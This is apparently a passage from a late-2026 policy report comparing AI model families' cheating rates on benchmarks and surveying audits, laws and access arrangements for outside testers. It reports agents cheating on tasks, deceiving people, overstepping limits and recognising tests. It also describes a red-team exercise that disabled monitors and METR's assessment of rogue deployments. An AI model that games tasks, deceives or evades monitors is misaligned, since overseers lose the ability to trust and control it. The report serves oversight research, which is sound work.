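Differences within a family are large. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated about four times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and almost exactly as often as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol's rate was much closer to Grok 4.7's than to Astra's. The ranking also changes with the task. Of the nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated least on mathematical research and most on software engineering.

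Phan and colleagues first ran each agent in its developer's own harness, the software through which a model runs commands and opens files. They then ran six of the models in a common harness. Excluding the sycophancy category, Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 41.6%, the lowest of the six, to 96.6%, the highest. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. The first arrangement is fairer to customers, who mostly use the developer's software, and the second is better for comparing the models themselves, so neither ranking is definitive.

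Small changes in wording also affect results. In the chess task, agents cheated far less when one sentence of the prompt was changed to ask them to demonstrate their chess ability against other players. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less, so suspicion of a test seems to have less effect here than in the study by OpenAI and Apollo.

### What Gray Swan's tracker adds

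Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December, which includes a cheating test with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

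Gray Swan has commercial ties to AI companies. It runs private tests for them and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, which also makes models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia, whose models did badly on tests of both cheating and resistance to hidden instructions.

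CheatBench and the tracker report different rates of cheating. GPT-6 Astra scores 47% overall on CheatBench, but Gray Swan puts it in a group of models with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. Both sources show Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating far more often than Claude Opus 5.5, and this comparison is more useful than the rates themselves. Two groups found the gap using different tasks, and it is too large to blame on a few odd scenarios.

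On both shared tests, the model that cheated least came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet a reader of the system cards could reasonably conclude that these two companies make the models that misbehave. The cards include outside findings, often with rates, about deception and sabotage by Claude and GPT models, but no outside rate for Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.20.

These results don't show that Google's models are generally less trustworthy. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line of models, so comparing it with Opus 5.5 is not quite fair. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the tracker's test of hidden instructions, where attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The evidence supports narrow claims, such as that Grok 4.7 cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks like these. None of the 2026 comparisons measured scheming across all the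 families, so the evidence can't show that one family schemes more than another.

### Does publishing more only hurt the open companies?

A company that publishes outside findings gives its critics material. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* uses results from UK AISI and Apollo against OpenAI, and those results were available because OpenAI printed them in its card. Nobody could write the same essay about Grok 4.20's audit. Apollo Research also noted that people sometimes misunderstood its advice on Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic published it. If companies get bad press every time they publish an honest card, they may publish less, and demands for more detail could backfire.

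The risk is real, and it is a reason to change how people read the cards. A careful reader can divide the findings by the number of tests, check how serious each one is, and treat a missing result as unknown instead of good. Openness then harms a company much less. It can even help. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied outside testing. Headlines will still be unfair to open companies, but bad press has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic, which both continued to publish unflattering outside results after the coverage of Opus 4.

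### Can tests after release replace early access?

CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker are the best comparisons of cheating so far, and both test models that are already public. This is a serious argument against worrying too much about early access, and it is largely right for ranking model families, because testers who wait until release can examine many models with the same method.

Outside testers often can't see why a closed model did what it did. Apollo needed special permission to read the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for its study with OpenAI. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

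Tests of public models also miss models that the public can't use. Nobody outside OpenAI could run GPT-6.1 Astra through CheatBench, and Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. Results that arrive after release also can't affect the decision to release. Shared public tests are therefore better than early access for comparing model families, but early access is better for stopping the release of a bad model.

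### Does capability explain the pattern?

Perhaps there are more findings about Claude and GPT because they are the most capable models, and only capable models can scheme well. In that case, uneven testing would matter less than it seems. Apollo's 2025 comparison supports this explanation, since more capable models schemed more on average. Phan and colleagues also support it with a comparison of older and newer models on matched examples from four of their tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often even when they found one.

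Capability does not reliably predict how a particular model will behave. UK AISI found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating, and suggested that the details of training matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but falsified labels about 200 times less often. Even GPT-5, an older model, behaved well only on some tasks, cheating on 95% of CheatBench's photograph tasks and 5% of its protein design tasks.

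Capability also affects testing. Outsiders have more reason to examine the most capable models, so they are more likely to get access to them, but these models are often better at recognising tests, which makes scheming harder to detect. A simple comparison of capability with published findings mixes these effects with any real tendency to scheme. Capability can't explain the missing result for Grok 4.20, because outsiders audited that model for scheming and xAI didn't publish what they found.

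## Periodic assessments, audits and laws that could even out access

xAI had outsiders audit Grok 4.20 for scheming and kept the result to itself. Three things determine whether an assessment, audit or law could close gaps like this: whether it requires access for outsiders, whether it requires publication of their findings, and which developers it covers. Several arrangements from the past two years do well on one or two of these, but none so far does well on all three.

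### METR's assessment of four companies at once

In a single assessment, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not the public would ever get them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

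All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR considered what the companies' training methods reward, and the companies said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Training it that way would make it poor evidence of why a model acted.

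METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It drew its evidence from system cards, cheating in its own tests, and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which make up much of what outside testers have contributed to system cards.

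The four companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a notice, and made only minor edits and additions in response. OpenAI did have a right of approval over METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a right can let a company suppress an unwelcome conclusion in a report about itself, but in the joint report it could have let one company hold back the findings about all four.

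The companies could still limit the report in other ways. Each could redact or anonymise its own private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved its information for release, so a fifth company could have started and dropped out without readers knowing.

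METR also made concessions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It admits that its need for good relations with them influenced the design. This is frustrating for anyone who wants to compare model families, because METR had similar access to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Muse models at the same time, yet its summary does not rank them by how often they deceive. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, which would be much more useful if it reported even the same few measurements for each company.

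### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let METR check its written arguments about risk. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what public readers would not see.

METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Outsiders would have struggled to reach that judgement alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some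 of which METR had seen through other work with the company.

The review most relevant to scheming came in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

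METR had far more access for an assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the work and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

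Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap".

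That is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it would not justify withholding a misalignment finding. Other developers could copy the part of the agreement that gave METR the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material.

All five reviews concern Anthropic. As of early November, METR also listed several pieces of work on OpenAI, but none on Google, Meta or xAI alone. Voluntary reviews like these add to what is known about the companies already examined most, so they don't make information more even across companies.

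### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the largest general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

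METR's (2026) guide to AI safety laws explains that, under the code, a developer should engage independent outside testers for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for its most capable models. The testers should have adequate resources, including staff, computing power and information. They should have adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. The code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days.

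Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model as well as the risks of weapons, hacking and manipulation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that the code lists deception among the possible causes of loss of control. A scheming test therefore clearly belongs in the assessment, but it does not clearly fall under the voluntary agreements between American developers and CAISI.

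A developer does not have to engage outside testers in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early and could not find anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. For misalignment, the first exception is the bigger problem, because a developer may need an outside test to discover that its new model is less safe than the last one. For example, Claude Mythos 5 did much worse than Opus 4.8 on UK AISI's sabotage test.

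The wording also leaves developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the AI Office gained its powers, and Apollo had three days to test it. This may not have been a breach, because the 20 days are only a recommendation. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels because the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

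The code's publication requirements are weaker. A developer has to send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the European market, and the report must describe, among other things, any involvement of outside testers. The developer has to publish a summary only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can redact parts of the summary. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about an audit like the one xAI arranged for Grok 4.20. That could make the models safer, but it doesn't help readers compare Grok with Claude.

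In principle, the Act covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and offers it in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office can also exempt models above this threshold and include models below it. The Act therefore gives the office a way to reach Chinese developers and Mistral, which no American arrangement has reached.

### California, New York and Illinois

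California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its obligations apply to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside testers were involved.

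The disclosure about outside testers doesn't have to include what they found. A company can say only that outsiders tested its model for scheming, which is roughly what xAI did for Grok 4.20 in April. A finding might still appear in the summary of risk assessments if the company's safety framework includes scheming tests in those assessments. Large developers have to publish such a framework and follow it, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. But because each company writes its own framework, it can avoid violations by promising little.

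SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so Apollo's results for Muse Spark or Claude Opus 4 would not count.

SB 53 may be hard to enforce. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The law protects whistleblowers, including employees who report false statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not require an inspector to visit the company and compare an outside tester's results with the published summary.

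New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is very similar. It mainly adds requirements for more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reports, due within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

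This is the only one of the three state laws that requires a developer to publish an outsider's report. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The auditor could reveal that a company never ran outside tests for scheming, or that it left the results out of a summary that should have included them, but only if the company committed to those tests in its framework.

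The Illinois audits are also more than a year away. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The paper also finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A federal law based on that consensus could extend California's rules to every state, but it could also cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

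### The six companies' pledge to hire auditors

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have promised outside audits much sooner. On 29 September 2026 their leaders signed a one-page accord at the White House. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as light regulation. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

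At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same January date.

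Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord also doesn't settle who qualifies as an auditor or what an auditor may see. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the published commitments requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings. Since the minimum standards are due a month after the auditors are, the first auditors may have no agreed standard to measure a company against.

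It is also unclear whether the auditors will look for scheming. The accord calls for companies to monitor the alignment of their models, but its examples are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that properly at xAI without measuring how often Grok deceives people.

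The accord's strength is its coverage of American companies. Meta and xAI have both signed it, although Meta has not signed the European code or an agreement with CAISI, and xAI was not part of METR's joint report. The accord does not require the six companies to give their auditors similar access or publish similar summaries, but if they did, it could do more to even out the record than any American law now in force.

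### Proposals for audits with deeper access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), from research groups, universities and testing organisations, propose a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims using non-public information such as model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, including unintended behaviour by AI systems. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company prefers, and their conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

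The proposal grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. They recommend that the leading companies soon adopt the second level, which requires auditors to have more private information and rely less on what the company says. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Grades like these would help readers of system cards, who often can't tell whether a model was tested for three days or investigated in depth.

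In an "embedded assessment," outside testers work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks a current model would find it very hard to do the same, because it has to plan in a readable chain of thought.

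*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and the research group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site therefore does not guarantee good access. Both groups returned for three weeks to test OpenAI's monitoring, and reported new weaknesses in October.

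The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and those of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that the assessors work continuously, check alignment throughout a model's life and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unflattering, and the assessors would have to disclose whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious problems would be reported to the company's board and, if it failed to act, eventually to a government body.

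Embedded assessment would solve several problems with system cards. Assessors who work inside a company all year can study models it decides not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and don't have to fit their work into the last three days before a launch. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which have made the firmest promises, already let outsiders examine their models most often. Unless other companies follow them, embedded assessment will initially make the record more uneven.

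### Apollo's case for access to model internals

Giving outside testers more time and better terms will not be enough if models recognise the tests. In Apollo's experiment with OpenAI, removing o3's reasoning about being evaluated raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary tester could not have run this experiment because it required editing the model's reasoning.

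Reading the chain of thought is also not enough to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, but the model mentioned such awareness only 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants testers to get the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, and the internal activations. If a company can suppress a model's sense of being tested, it should give outsiders an equivalent tool.

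Anthropic used such a tool in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo might have been able to give a verdict on that model if it had had the same tool. Suppressing part of a model's internal state may change its behaviour in other ways, so the results would still need careful interpretation.

### Security, cost and the independence of auditors

The most serious objection to deep access is security. Besides the risk that someone reconstructs parts of a model, testers who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Testers are also targets for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Embedding assessors on a company's premises can reduce some of these risks, because the company can supervise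 them and restrict what they take away. But they may also come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest keeping them away from other projects, vetting them and restricting which companies they can join afterwards.

Developers may also fear that assessors will uncover something that damages their reputation or leads to a lawsuit. The proposal addresses this with rules agreed in advance on publication, redaction and what happens if a court demands documents. These rules can protect trade secrets, but they can't fully protect a company from bad news without making the assessment useless to everyone else.

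Audits cost companies money, mainly for staff time. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would help. Leading companies such as OpenAI can easily afford the expense, but yearly audits might be a real burden for a small developer. The revenue threshold in the state laws exempts small firms, which leaves their models unexamined.

Independence is harder to secure. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can pick one that asks few questions. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for Apollo and METR, which could become auditors and gain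 work from strict rules, although those rules would also restrict them.

METR's experience suggests that payment is only part of the problem. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it softened its joint report because it depends on them for access. Bank and nuclear plant inspectors are in a stronger position because the law gives them access even if the company disliked their last report. Without a similar right, an AI auditor risks losing access if it offends a developer. Even the European code, which comes closest to granting this right, lets the company choose its tester.

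The table compares the arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Does it require access? | Does it require publication of findings? | Which developers does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's joint risk report | No, companies volunteered and could leave silently | No, but companies could not veto the report, only withhold private information | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No, Anthropic volunteered | No, and Anthropic could redact, or in one case veto | Anthropic |
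| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | To the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories; others under the Act must comply by other means |
| California's SB 53 | No | A summary of the developer's risk assessments and of how far outsiders were involved | Large developers above the computing and revenue thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
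| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, for an auditor of procedures | A summary and a redacted audit report | Much the same as California |
| White House accord | Companies pledge to hire an auditor, with no defined access | No | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| Frontier AI auditing (proposal) | Yes, deeper at higher levels | Yes, in summarised or redacted form | All frontier developers |
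| Embedded assessment (proposal, partly promised) | Yes, similar to an employee's | Yes, at least every quarter | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed so far |
| Apollo's access to internals (proposal) | Yes, equivalent to that of the company's own testers | Not addressed | All frontier developers |
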